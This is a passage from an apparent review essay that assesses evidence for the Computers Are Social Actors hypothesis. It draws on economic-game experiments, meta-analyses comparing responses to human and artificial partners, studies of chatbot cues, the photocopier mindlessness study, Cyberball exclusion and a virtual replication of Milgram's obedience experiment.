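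People in these groups delegated 41 per cent of their decisions, and their partners expected delegation to be common. If the partners had weighted the two responses accordingly, their score should have been about 0.67. They seem to have ignored the possibility of a machine altogether. This fits the milder version of CASA, in which social treatment is the default. A more ordinary explanation is that the other player was more likely than not to have made the decision, and would receive the money in any case.

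A separate group of 647 people tried, for a bonus, to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. They did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 per cent of the time. They were more accurate when they could also read the reasons given for each decision, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical.

An earlier experiment found that disclosure had a larger negative effect. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a person or a learning program, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The program was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate, but it lost this advantage when they knew what it was. Karpus and colleagues describe this result as a collapse in cooperation once people know they are playing with a machine.

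This result is harder to explain by self-interest than the results of one-off games, because the game is repeated. When a program returns cooperation, players earn more by cooperating round after round than by mutual defection, so those who refuse to cooperate lose money themselves. Indifference to the machine's winnings doesn't explain that choice. These players may have doubted that the program would reciprocate, or may never have tried cooperating for long enough to find out.

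Both experiments suggest that hiding the fact that a partner is a machine can make people more cooperative. This is an argument against disclosure, but people are entitled to know what they are dealing with, even if they cooperate less as a result. In a game where the machine's owner stands to gain, more cooperation is also not always better for the person who cooperates.

### Language models that gain cooperation

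*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) points out that few experiments have put language models into games where real people's earnings depend on the outcome. One of them, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), found that telling people their partner is a machine need not reduce cooperation. Chinese students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before every choice. Some played with other students, and others with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The students playing with GPT-4 knew from the start that their partners were machines.

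The fair version balanced its own interests against the common interest and slightly favoured its own. Students cooperated with it about as much as with each other (d = −0.11, not statistically significant). They cooperated much less with the selfish version (d = −0.97), but also less with the version that always cooperated (d = −0.52). They seem to have exploited its kindness, much as people did in Karpus and colleagues' trust game. Although the fair version sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, students who played with it expected more cooperation from others in their position than did students who played with people.

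The researchers conclude that a fair agent overcomes the machine penalty, their term for people's lower cooperation with machines. With 144 students in each condition, the result is compatible with a remaining penalty of up to about a third of a standard deviation. The fair agent also reached agreements to cooperate more often than students did, and students found its messages clearer and more courteous, so a person who wrote equally good messages might have gained still more cooperation. The students broke their promises to machines more often than their promises to people, which suggests that the label still affected their behavior.

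In a second version of the experiment, the researchers told students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results were the same. This suggests that the results don't depend on exactly what students are told about their partners, at least for an agent that talks and behaves like this one. The experiment is weaker evidence about generosity, because the article's main text does not explain who, if anyone, received the agents' winnings.

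People can also expect too much of language models. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 students in Edinburgh played a three-player game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If all three reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all pick zero and share the prize. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who picked zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate.

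Some of the drop may have come from practice, since everyone played against the models after playing against people. But the explanations suggest that at least some students adjusted their play because they thought highly of the models, although ChatGPT and Claude had both picked 50.

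## Which responses, cues and settings matter across many studies

Most of the experiments on politeness, flattery, closeness and games were too small to give precise answers, and they used very different machines. A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. With enough studies, researchers can see which social responses depend on whether the partner is a person, and whether the machine's appearance or the setting matters. But pooling doesn't remove a flaw that all the studies share.

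### Partners who perform equally well

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 studies. Each study compared people's responses to a partner they believed was human with their responses to one they believed was an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, a virtual character or a robot. Both partners had the same role and did the task equally well, so better performance could not explain a preference for the human.

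The researchers sorted the results into 23 response types and averaged the results within each type. The table gives ten of these averages as Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. A negative number means the response was weaker towards the agent.

| Response | Difference (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency to the partner | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
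| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
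| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

Attributing agency means believing that the partner acts intentionally. Prosocial behaviour includes sharing money in a dictator game and considering the partner's point of view in a joint task. Moral engagement covers guilt, moral acts and moral intentions. Social presence is the feeling of being with a real social partner. People show behavioural trust when they take a risk that depends on the partner, and social alignment when they follow the partner's advice or adapt their movements to the partner's.

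People rely on a machine about as much as on an equally capable person and tell it about as much, but they are less generous to it and feel less guilty about treating it badly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value artificial agents as much as humans for what they can do, but less for their own sake.

The estimate for prosocial behaviour (−0.65) is the most striking, but it comes from only nine studies and may overstate how little people care about machines. Most of the studies that von Schenk and colleagues checked did not specify who would receive the machine's earnings. If the same is true of these nine, the estimate partly reflects people's reluctance to give money to nobody.

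The researchers found little sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. But they checked for it only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not check the results on prosocial behaviour, moral engagement or self-disclosure. They also devised their categories after seeing what the studies had measured. The line between prosocial behaviour and strategic choices in games is blurred, since a player can cooperate out of kindness or self-interest.

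An average near zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out. For example, some of the nine studies of self-disclosure may have found more openness towards machines and others less. About 88 per cent of the variation in the likeability results came from real differences between studies rather than from chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that in about one study in five, the true effect would be that people liked the agent more than the person.

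### What these gaps say about CASA

The media equation predicts no gap in any row of the table, so the gaps in generosity, guilt and liking count against it. These gaps come from label comparisons, but only cue comparisons can test the weaker claim that people apply social rules to machines at all.

The rows near zero support CASA less than they appear to. Zhou and colleagues included only partners who performed equally well, so we would expect people to trust the human and machine partners equally whether they treated the machine socially or as a reliable tool. A driver, for example, may follow a satnav as readily as a well-informed passenger without treating the satnav as a companion.

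Self-disclosure is harder to explain this way, because people who confide in a partner usually want more than accurate information. But people also confide in diaries, so Moon's comparison of cues is better evidence of a social rule than self-disclosure alone.

The table also covers an earlier generation of machines. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the agents followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a person secretly operating them, and most participants met their agent only once. For rapport, empathy and similar qualities, the average across these older studies is −0.16, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.09. Kleinert and colleagues have since found slightly lower closeness under an AI label, a difference of −0.24, which is well within that interval.

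### Appearance and live contact

In many of the pooled studies, the agent differed from the human in appearance or voice as well as in label. Zhou and colleagues allowed these differences because researchers often use them to make the label believable. A participant might meet a research assistant in one condition and a plastic robot in the other. The difference in responses between the conditions then measures a reaction to the robot's body as well as to the knowledge that it is a machine.

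This turned out to matter a great deal. The next table compares groups of studies in which the gap was larger or smaller.

| Response | Where the gap was larger | Where it was smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | Different appearance: −0.54 | Same appearance: −0.06 |
| Perceived competence | Different appearance: −0.61 | Same appearance: −0.17 |
| Perceived competence | Face to face: −0.71 | Through a computer: −0.28 |
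| Attributing agency | Face to face: −1.25 | Through a computer: −0.37 |
| Attributing responsibility | Imagined: −0.63 | Live: −0.19 |
| Rapport, empathy and similar qualities | Imagined: −0.71 | Live: 0.08 |

In the eleven studies where the partners looked alike, people liked the supposed machine almost as much as the supposed human (the interval for likeability runs from −0.27 to 0.15). These studies come closest to comparing the labels alone, so much of the overall dislike of agents seems to come from how the agents looked in these experiments.

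The difference between imagined and live encounters matters just as much when interpreting other research. In five studies, participants read a description of a human or an artificial partner and imagined dealing with it. They expected a machine to be much worse than a human at relating to them. In the twelve studies where people interacted with their partner, this gap disappeared. People who imagine a conversation with a machine draw on their general opinion of machines, which may poorly predict how they react in a real one.

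Nobody randomly assigned studies to use robots or text, and a large number of participants does not fix this weakness in the comparisons. Robots look different from people and usually meet them face to face, so the first four rows of the table may partly reflect the same difference between robots and programs on a screen. In the studies of responsibility, every imagined encounter took place online and every live one in a laboratory, so the effect of imagining the encounter cannot be separated from the effect of the setting. Zhou and colleagues tested each feature on its own because they had too few studies to test several together.

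People may well attribute less agency to a chatbot even in a text window. In the seven studies where people interacted through a computer, the estimated gap in agency was −0.37, about as large as the average gap in moral engagement. The paper also says that the gap disappeared in these studies, but it only stopped being statistically significant.

The activity also mattered. People liked agents less than humans in games (−0.83, from only four studies) and in service encounters (−0.59), but the gap was small and uncertain in conversations (−0.13) and in teaching (0.10). In six studies of encounters where the two sides had opposing interests, people were more satisfied with an agent than with a human, by about half a standard deviation. Perhaps it is less embarrassing to be beaten or refused by a machine than by a person.

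People typically talk with a language model live, through a computer, in a text window that looks the same whoever is typing. Gaps were smaller in each of these conditions, at least for some responses. The gaps for generosity and guilt varied so little from study to study that the researchers did not look for conditions that changed them, though with eight or nine studies they could easily have missed some.

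### Adding human-like cues

Studies that compare cues test CASA more directly. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of such studies with text chatbots. In healthcare, Qin et al. (2025) pooled 25 studies, with 4,525 people, of social cues in the way chatbots communicate. The cues improved people's evaluations of the chatbot by 0.45 standard deviations and their psychological outcomes by 0.49. Few of the studies measured physical health or other tangible outcomes.

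An effect of nearly half a standard deviation is good evidence that a machine's manner matters. It is less clear that people are following a social rule, because a health chatbot that writes warmly may also be easier to understand, and better writing would improve a leaflet too.

An earlier meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues (2021) gives some support to this more practical explanation. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) reports that it covered 108 samples with 11,053 people. Customers were moderately more willing to use service robots and similar agents that seemed human-like, mainly because these agents also seemed intelligent, useful and easy to use, and less because of rapport.

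The effect of a cue can also depend on which other cues are present. In experiments by Seeger and colleagues, which Borges and Gill also describe, signals such as emoticons and typing indicators made a chatbot seem less human when it had no other human-like features, but more human when it also had a human name or a conversational style. Araujo (2018) gave a chatbot both a human name, Jamie, and informal language. People attributed more human qualities to it, both on questions about attributions they would knowingly endorse and on questions designed to catch those they would not. Because he changed the name and the language together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

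Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026), in *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, studied combinations of design features across 165 studies with 54,917 people. Several combinations, involving a human-like appearance, a name, female gender and abilities such as flexible conversation, made users feel that they were dealing with a social partner. Removing a single cue, such as the name, may therefore not remove that feeling.

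They also found that social presence, the feeling of dealing with a social partner, was strongly associated with customers' satisfaction, engagement and loyalty, and more weakly with their well-being. These links are difficult to interpret because social presence is itself a response to the chatbot. A customer whose problem the chatbot has just solved may rate it higher on everything, including how much it felt like a person.

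### When seeming like a machine helps

In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) compared customers' responses to human employees with their responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. They pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies with 281,954 respondents. Customers tended to think less of the automated agents than of human employees, but chose them and bought from them about as often.

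This resembles the difference Zhou and colleagues found between judging a partner and relying on it. It is also a poor test of social treatment, because customers mainly want the product, and coffee tastes the same whether a person or a robot pours it.

Gelbrich and colleagues found that the conditions under which customers accepted one type of automated agent did not carry over to the other two, and sometimes had the opposite effect. A social presence clearly benefited only one type. All three could benefit from qualities that customers associate with machines, including some usually seen as drawbacks. The researchers therefore describe automated agents as hybrids that people experience as partly human-like and partly mechanical. If that is right, asking whether people treat chatbots "like people" or "like tools" leaves out a common case, in which a user enjoys a chatbot's friendliness and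 also likes that it never gets tired.

They point out that customers also respond better to human employees who use their names. A name may therefore not narrow the gap between automated agents and human employees, although earlier researchers had suggested that it helps an agent by giving it a human touch. This would make the name irrelevant to a manager deciding whether to replace staff, but it would still support CASA, because people would be responding to the same cue in both humans and machines.

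Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) gave language-model chatbots different personalities in three experiments with 395 German speakers (*The Artificial Personality Model*). Aggressive humour reduced satisfaction and social presence, while friendly humour tended to increase both. People were less satisfied with a less helpful chatbot and less inclined to keep using it. Making a chatbot more monotonous and machine-like changed how artificial it seemed, but had no clear effect on what people thought of using it. The samples were too small to show that artificiality makes no difference, and the trust scale was unreliable.

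Cues may also need to come from the machine itself. Calling a program "thoughtful" in an article seems to matter much less than having the program make a joke. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read descriptions of language models or recommendation systems, some in human-like terms and some in plain ones. Pooled over the two technologies, the wording made no detectable difference to how much people's opinions of AI changed on any outcome, and for all but one outcome the evidence favoured no effect.

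### A survey cited in support of CASA

Dregger and colleagues write that CASA's "core assumption remains valid", although it may have limits with desktop computers. For the first claim they cite *CASA in Action* (Xue, Dzitkowska-Zabielska and colleagues, 2026), which is not a replication with modern AI, though the citation alone would suggest that it is.

Researchers studied AI fitness coaches, which watch people exercise at home and correct their movements. They first analysed 17,582 customer reviews to find out which features users mentioned. Then they showed Chinese consumers a three-minute video about such coaches and collected 599 usable questionnaire responses. Participants rated the coaches on five features, including how human and interactive they seemed. They also rated their own trust, engagement and willingness to follow the coach's advice.

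People who rated the features higher also reported more trust, and those who reported more trust said they were more willing to comply. With the other features held constant, someone who rated the coach one standard deviation higher on humanness would score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on confidence in its competence and 0.23 higher on emotional trust. For interactivity, the corresponding figures were 0.27 and 0.24.

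The study does not test whether people apply social rules to machines. The researchers did not vary any feature of the coach or include a human coach for comparison, and participants rated a video instead of training with the product. People who liked the video may have rated every feature highly. Some of the features are not social cues from the machine. "Visibility" is about clear displays of progress, and "sociability" includes contact with friends and other users through the platform.

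Xue and colleagues assumed CASA when interpreting their survey answers, so the survey is not evidence that CASA's core assumption still holds. If humanness had been unrelated to trust, they could have concluded that it doesn't matter for fitness coaches and still accepted CASA. The experiments by Dregger and colleagues are better evidence because they changed a chatbot's personality and found a difference.

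### Whether the responses fade

Heyselaar thought her replication failed because desktop computers are no longer novel. Borges and Gill instead think the threshold for a social response has risen, so a plain desktop computer no longer triggers one, but an assistant with a name, a phone number and a place in a group chat does.

Their own evidence is a story about Liv, an assistant that the first author built on a language model and added to his group chats for two months, along with interviews with twelve group members. One friend complained that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. The example is vivid, but it comes from the person who built Liv and proposed the theory. To show that the threshold has risen, researchers would also need good evidence that it used to be lower, and the first politeness experiments were too small to provide it.

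A better test is to repeat an old chatbot experiment. In *Menselijke chatbots*, Liebrecht and Van der Weegen (2019) had 125 people talk to a travel company's customer service chatbot. For some, it used a "conversational human voice", meaning it addressed them personally, used informal language and invited replies. This made the chatbot feel more like a social partner, which improved people's attitude to the brand.

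*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication, which did not copy the original study in every detail. The human voice again increased social presence, which in turn improved attitudes to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller, and the chatbot's style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent it seemed.

Heyselaar's theory predicts smaller effects, but they would be likely even if people had not changed. With about 62 people for each style, the original experiment could detect only differences of at least a third of a standard deviation, so any significant result probably overestimated the effect. Customers may also have grown used to chatty customer service, which would make the style less noticeable without making people less social towards machines. The size of the main effect matters less here than the fact that it lasted through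 seven years of rapid change in chatbots.

Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, attributes customers' negative reactions to automated agents partly to unfamiliarity, which implies that people should warm to machines as they get used to them. Zhou and colleagues used publication year as a rough measure of change over time and did not find that it robustly altered the gap between humans and agents. If people had gradually stopped treating machines socially, the gap should have widened between 2003 and 2024, though improvements in the machines could have offset this.

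Comparisons between more and less experienced users also have inconsistent results. Experienced computer users responded more to flattery than novices in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, and daily users of AI were slightly more polite to it in Lazebnik and colleagues' study. But people who had used ChatGPT before did not treat its decisions in economic games any better than people who had not. In all three comparisons, the groups may differ in more than experience.

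Following the same people over time avoids that problem, but few researchers have done so. *How human are our machines?* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, includes a study of children who had a social robot at home for eight weeks. It found no robust long-term link between the children's sense of the robot's social presence and how much of a companion they felt it was. This result doesn't show whether either feeling grew or faded. In the thesis's two experiments, people did not return a robot's help, even when it had a face, and those who saw a robot as a teammate felt no more team spirit than those who did not.

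Juquelier and colleagues found that social presence affected customers less in long-term and emotionally charged encounters. This may be because people stop feeling that the agent is a social partner, or because they still feel it but care more about whether the agent solves their problem.

A study by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) comes closest to the pen-friend experiment that would settle the matter. It compared daily use of a supportive chatbot with daily contact with a human stranger. The stranger did more to reduce loneliness, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, but people can be fond of a companion that does them little good. Nobody has yet measured whether people's politeness, reciprocity or closeness towards a language model declines over hundreds of conversations.

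### Differences between people

Reeves and Nass thought the media equation applied to everyone. Fabes and colleagues try to explain why users vary, and argue that this variation would be narrower and simpler if people responded to AI purely as a tool. This is doubtful, since people also differ a great deal in how they feel about their cars.

Zhou and colleagues found no participant characteristic that robustly changed the gap between humans and agents. Individuals may still differ, because they could only compare whole studies, for example those with an older average age or a larger share of women. If lonely people respond strongly to machines and others hardly at all, but every study contains a similar mix, comparing averages will miss the difference. The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of about 29, and mostly from Western countries.

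Measuring individuals directly is more promising. In two of their experiments, Dregger and colleagues asked people how readily they attribute human qualities to things in general. Those who did so more readily tended to see more conscientiousness and humour in the chatbot, but also more manipulation. The researchers are cautious about this finding because few participants were strongly inclined to attribute human qualities to things.

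Averages can also mislead when a cue attracts some users and puts off others, as the anxious chatbot did in Castiello and colleagues' first experiment. A study that reports only the average would then show a weak effect or none.

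## Why people who know better might still respond socially

People follow a machine's advice and confide in it about as much as they would with an equally capable person, but they share less money with it and feel less guilty about exploiting it. A good explanation of social responses to machines has to account for both facts. Nass and Moon attributed the responses to mindlessness, and other researchers have since proposed several other explanations.

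### Mindlessness and the photocopier

Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz argued that much behaviour that looks thoughtful follows a script, a remembered sequence of what usually happens in a familiar situation. A cue starts the script, and people then overlook details that would matter if they stopped to think.

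Their best-known experiment took place at a photocopier in a New York university library. Just before someone put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to go first and copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one that would apply to anyone at a photocopier ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

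| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and start thinking only when agreeing would take some effort.

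If this is right, someone could know that a computer is a machine and still be polite to it. Like the people at the photocopier, she has the relevant information, but a familiar cue such as praise or a question starts the script before she uses that information.

However, the photocopier experiment is weak support for this theory. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that across all 120 people the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11 points, so the true effect could well be zero. For small favours the gain was 33 points, with a standard error of 14. But he warns that in a small study with many possible comparisons, any statistically significant difference is bound to look huge.

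The original analysis also grouped the empty reason with the real one and compared both with no reason. Testing for mindlessness requires comparing the empty reason alone with no reason. Of the people given the empty reason, 14 out of 15 agreed to the request, compared with 9 out of 15 of those given no reason. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for this difference. One of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show.

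Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran four studies based on the same procedure. In the first, people at a photocopier agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when he or she claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, included requests from the original experiment and did not reproduce its result. Gelman notes that the wording and conditions were not identical to the original's, and he found no exact replication.

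Langer and her co-authors replied that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is surely true, but it is much weaker than the claim people usually cite the experiment for. Unless researchers can predict when people will be mindless, they can explain either result, attributing a social response to mindlessness and the lack of one to mindfulness.

Langer and colleagues predicted that people become more mindless as an activity becomes more familiar, which matters for experienced computer users. They posted a pointless questionnaire to doctors, whom they assumed to be used to official letters, and to people chosen at random from the telephone directory. When the covering letter had a familiar form, 55 per cent of the doctors returned the questionnaire, compared with 32 per cent when it did not. The pattern was reversed in the other group, at 20 and 37 per cent. The researchers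 suggested afterwards that office workers probably receive a different kind of memo. With about 20 people in each group, neither pattern is reliable.

### The argument by elimination

Mindlessness could still explain how people treat computers even if the photocopier result was a fluke. Nass and Moon supported it mainly by ruling out other explanations. Experienced users who denied responding socially are very unlikely to have believed that computers were human, and Sundar and Nass's experiments counted against the idea that users are thinking of the programmer.

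Nass and Moon also reviewed a study in which people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. This is good evidence that people can accept a label without examining it, because the set doesn't affect the quality of the programmes. But nobody was treating the television as a person, so evidence that people respond mindlessly to machines is not automatically evidence that they respond socially to them.

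The argument by elimination works only if it rules out every plausible alternative. Ruling out false beliefs and imagined programmers still leaves pretence, for example, or a wish to please the experimenter. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) point out in *Building a Stronger CASA* that Nass and Moon said an object must have "enough" social cues before people respond to it socially, but did not say how many are enough. A researcher who finds no social response can therefore always say there were too few cues.

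Mindlessness explains the results of the economic games better than one might expect. In the photocopier experiment, the content of the reason seemed to matter only when agreeing took some effort. A player who has to give up real money to be kind to a machine has a similar incentive to think, and may then notice that the machine has no use for the money. On this account, people should be most social towards machines when it takes the least effort or money. But liking a machine takes neither, and people still tend to like machines less than people, which is a problem for this version of the theory. A questionnaire may prompt people to think about what they are rating, but that would make it harder to explain the high ratings that the Stanford group attributed to mindlessness.

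### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

The anthropomorphism that Nass and Moon rejected was a sincere belief that machines have human qualities. Kim and Sundar argued in 2012 that people can also attribute such qualities to a machine mindlessly, even if they would not endorse those attributions. Researchers usually measure the sincere, or mindful, kind by asking people directly whether a machine seems humanlike or machinelike. They measure the mindless kind by asking how well words such as "friendly", "sociable" and "personal" describe the machine.

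An experiment at Imperial College London gives this distinction some support. According to Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots*, 244 people aged 18 to 62 played an online ball-tossing game with another human and an AI agent, and knew which was which. In some games, the other human never threw the ball to the agent. Participants then threw to the agent more often, as people do when someone leaves out a human player. They also felt more sympathy for it. But they did not think worse of the human who had excluded it, though people tend to when the victim is a person.

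The researchers concluded that people mindlessly apply the rule of including everyone, but do not consciously regard an AI agent as comparable to a human. The sympathy participants reported fits this conclusion poorly, since people who say on a questionnaire that they feel sorry for a program are presumably aware of the feeling. Participants may also have thrown the ball to the agent for a less social reason, to make the game less dull when every ball came to them from the same person. The comparison with human victims came from earlier research, so the experiment cannot show that people compensated the agent as much as they would have compensated a person.

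The questions used to measure mindless anthropomorphism are also ambiguous. "Friendly" and "personal" are ordinary descriptions of well-designed software, so a high score doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden belief that the software is like a person. Scores for the two kinds of anthropomorphism can also rise together, as they did when Araujo gave a chatbot a human name and an informal style. The term "mindless anthropomorphism" may therefore name part of what needs explaining without explaining it.

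### The threshold model

In 2002, Blascovich and colleagues proposed a threshold model of how people respond to characters in virtual reality. In the model, people respond socially to a character if it behaves realistically enough, and the less they believe that a human controls it, the more realistic it has to be. This belief hardly affects automatic reactions, such as a start of alarm, because they require little realism, but it matters for deliberate ones, such as caring what the character thinks of you, which require more. Someone who knows that a character is artificial could therefore feel uneasy when it stares at her and still not mind what it thinks.

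The best evidence that people's reactions can conflict with what they know comes from experiments in which the situation was upsetting but people knew that nobody was there.

### Left out by a computer

Being ignored hurts, and researchers often study this with Cyberball, the ball-tossing game that the Imperial College researchers adapted. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes how Zadro and colleagues (2004) used it to test whether the hurt depends on who does the ignoring. Each participant controlled an on-screen figure that played catch with two others. Some participants received the ball throughout the game, while others received it only once or twice, at the start. The excluded players were angrier and reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence. This was true even when they knew a computer controlled the other figures, and even when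 the researchers had told them that a script determined every throw.

This is a particularly direct test because the players knew that their partners were machines and that the machines had made no decision about them. But some of the players' answers may have been literally true. A player who never gets the ball has less control over the game than one who does, and she may be annoyed simply because she is bored.

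Later findings make it less likely that boredom and frustration are the full explanation. *Facing ostracism* reports that people feel excluded even when receiving the ball costs them money, or when they believe that the other players belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Both are good reasons not to mind being left out, and knowing that a partner is a machine may be just one of many such reasons that do not stop exclusion from hurting.

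People react similarly to physical machines. In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues had participants toss a real ball with two robots that did not look human. Participants who received only 10 per cent of the throws, rather than a fair 33 per cent, felt excluded.

People still seem to mind being ignored by a machine less than being ignored by a person. *Who Ignores You Matters* reports a preregistered study of 117 people in which a co-worker in a factory setting either included or excluded them. The co-worker was a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Exclusion threatened people's sense of belonging, self-esteem and meaning most when it came from the human, and least when it came from the industrial robot. People tended to explain exclusion by the human as dislike, and exclusion by the robot as a mechanical or programming problem.

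These explanations suggest that being left out feels bad at once and people then work out what it means, so knowing that the other party is a machine can reduce the hurt without removing it. What they conclude may make the hurt worse if the other party is a person, while "it's a programming problem" is some comfort. But the study did not measure whether the hurt came before the interpretation, and the three co-workers differed in appearance as well as in kind.

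### Shocking a virtual woman

In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram found that many people would obey an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65 per cent of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Ethical rules now prevent researchers from deceiving and distressing people in this way, but Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) repeated much of the procedure without deception in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. Every participant knew that the victim was a computer-generated woman in a virtual-reality room.

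Participants read out word puzzles to this woman, called the Learner. Each time she gave a wrong answer, the participant had to turn up the voltage and press a button to shock her. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her. As the shocks grew stronger, she complained, said she had never agreed to this, and demanded to stop. Near the end, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. For another 11 participants, a screen hid her after a brief introduction. They saw her answers as text, and she never protested.

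Everyone in the hidden group gave all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 people in the visible group stopped early, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in such small groups. The difference was clearer in the interviews, where 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop because of how they felt about what was happening, compared with one of the 11 in the hidden group. Five of those 12 knew Milgram's study well, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers accounted for this.

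The participants also reacted physically. In the visible group, the average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 at the start of the task and 78 at the end. In the hidden group, it rose from 78 at rest to 82 at the start, then fell to 79 by the end. Skin conductance, which increases with arousal, was also higher in the visible group, especially during the later shocks.

When the Learner did not answer the 28th question, participants were supposed to count this as a mistake and give her a shock. People who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before doing so, compared with 7 seconds for those who could not. Eight of them read the question out again, and one called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter with apparent concern that the Learner wasn't answering. Two others later admitted that they had been stressing the correct answers to help her.

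Slater and colleagues explain this by distinguishing explicit from implicit knowledge. Participants knew explicitly that nobody was suffering, but everything they saw and heard gave them an implicit sense that their actions were hurting someone. Waiting fit that implicit sense that the Learner was in pain, despite what they explicitly knew. However, some participants may have waited for a more practical reason. The visible Learner sometimes paused and looked around before answering, as if she were thinking, so a participant might reasonably have given the program more time.

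The experiment is good evidence that people can be upset by something they know to be unreal, and the changes in heart rate and skin conductance are hard to explain as politeness or a wish to please the researchers. It is weaker evidence of why people were upset, because the visible Learner differed from the hidden one in her appearance, voice and protests. The researchers did not know whether protests in text, the version most relevant to chatbots, would have had the same effect.

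Slater and colleagues' experiment does not show how much knowing that the victim wasn't real weakened participants' reactions. All of the participants knew this, so their reactions can only be compared with those of Milgram's participants forty years earlier. Slater and colleagues thought the reactions were similar but less intense. However, the victim in their experiment also protested much less violently than Milgram's actor, which could explain the difference.

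In the virtual version, 17 of the 23 participants continued to the end, although about half had wanted to stop. This doesn't show that knowing the victim was virtual guided their decisions but not their feelings, a pattern that would fit the threshold model. Most of the people in Milgram's version also continued, and they thought the victim was real.

Other evidence fits the threshold model only in part. The model predicts large gaps for deliberate responses, and the gaps in guilt and generosity are large. But telling a partner something private is also deliberate, and the average gap for that is close to zero. Aharoni and Fridlund found that people used more interpersonal displays when they believed their interviewer was human. This counts against the model if such displays are automatic, but supports it if people produce them on purpose to make a good impression. The model can be tested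 only if researchers decide which responses are automatic before they see the results.

### Scripts learned for machines

According to Nass and Moon, mindlessness leads people to use scripts meant for other people when they deal with machines. Gambino and colleagues think this was plausible when talking machines were rare, but that people have since had enough practice to learn separate scripts for machines. People may follow these scripts just as mindlessly. Someone who barks "timer, ten minutes" at a smart speaker may be doing so out of habit, not because she has considered that it has no feelings.

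This can explain why Heyselaar's students were no kinder to the computer that had taught them. By 2022 they had years of experience with quiz programs and may have learned a routine for them that didn't include courtesy. Heyselaar's explanation from novelty implies that all social responses fade with time. This one does not, because a routine for companion chatbots could include a good deal of affection.

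The clearest evidence that people write to AI differently than to other people comes from a study by Tey and colleagues, which Gu, Chen and colleagues describe in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. All 1,261 participants worked with GPT-4, but some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI wrote more demandingly and expressed less positive emotion. Since the partner was the same, the difference must have come from what people believed about it.

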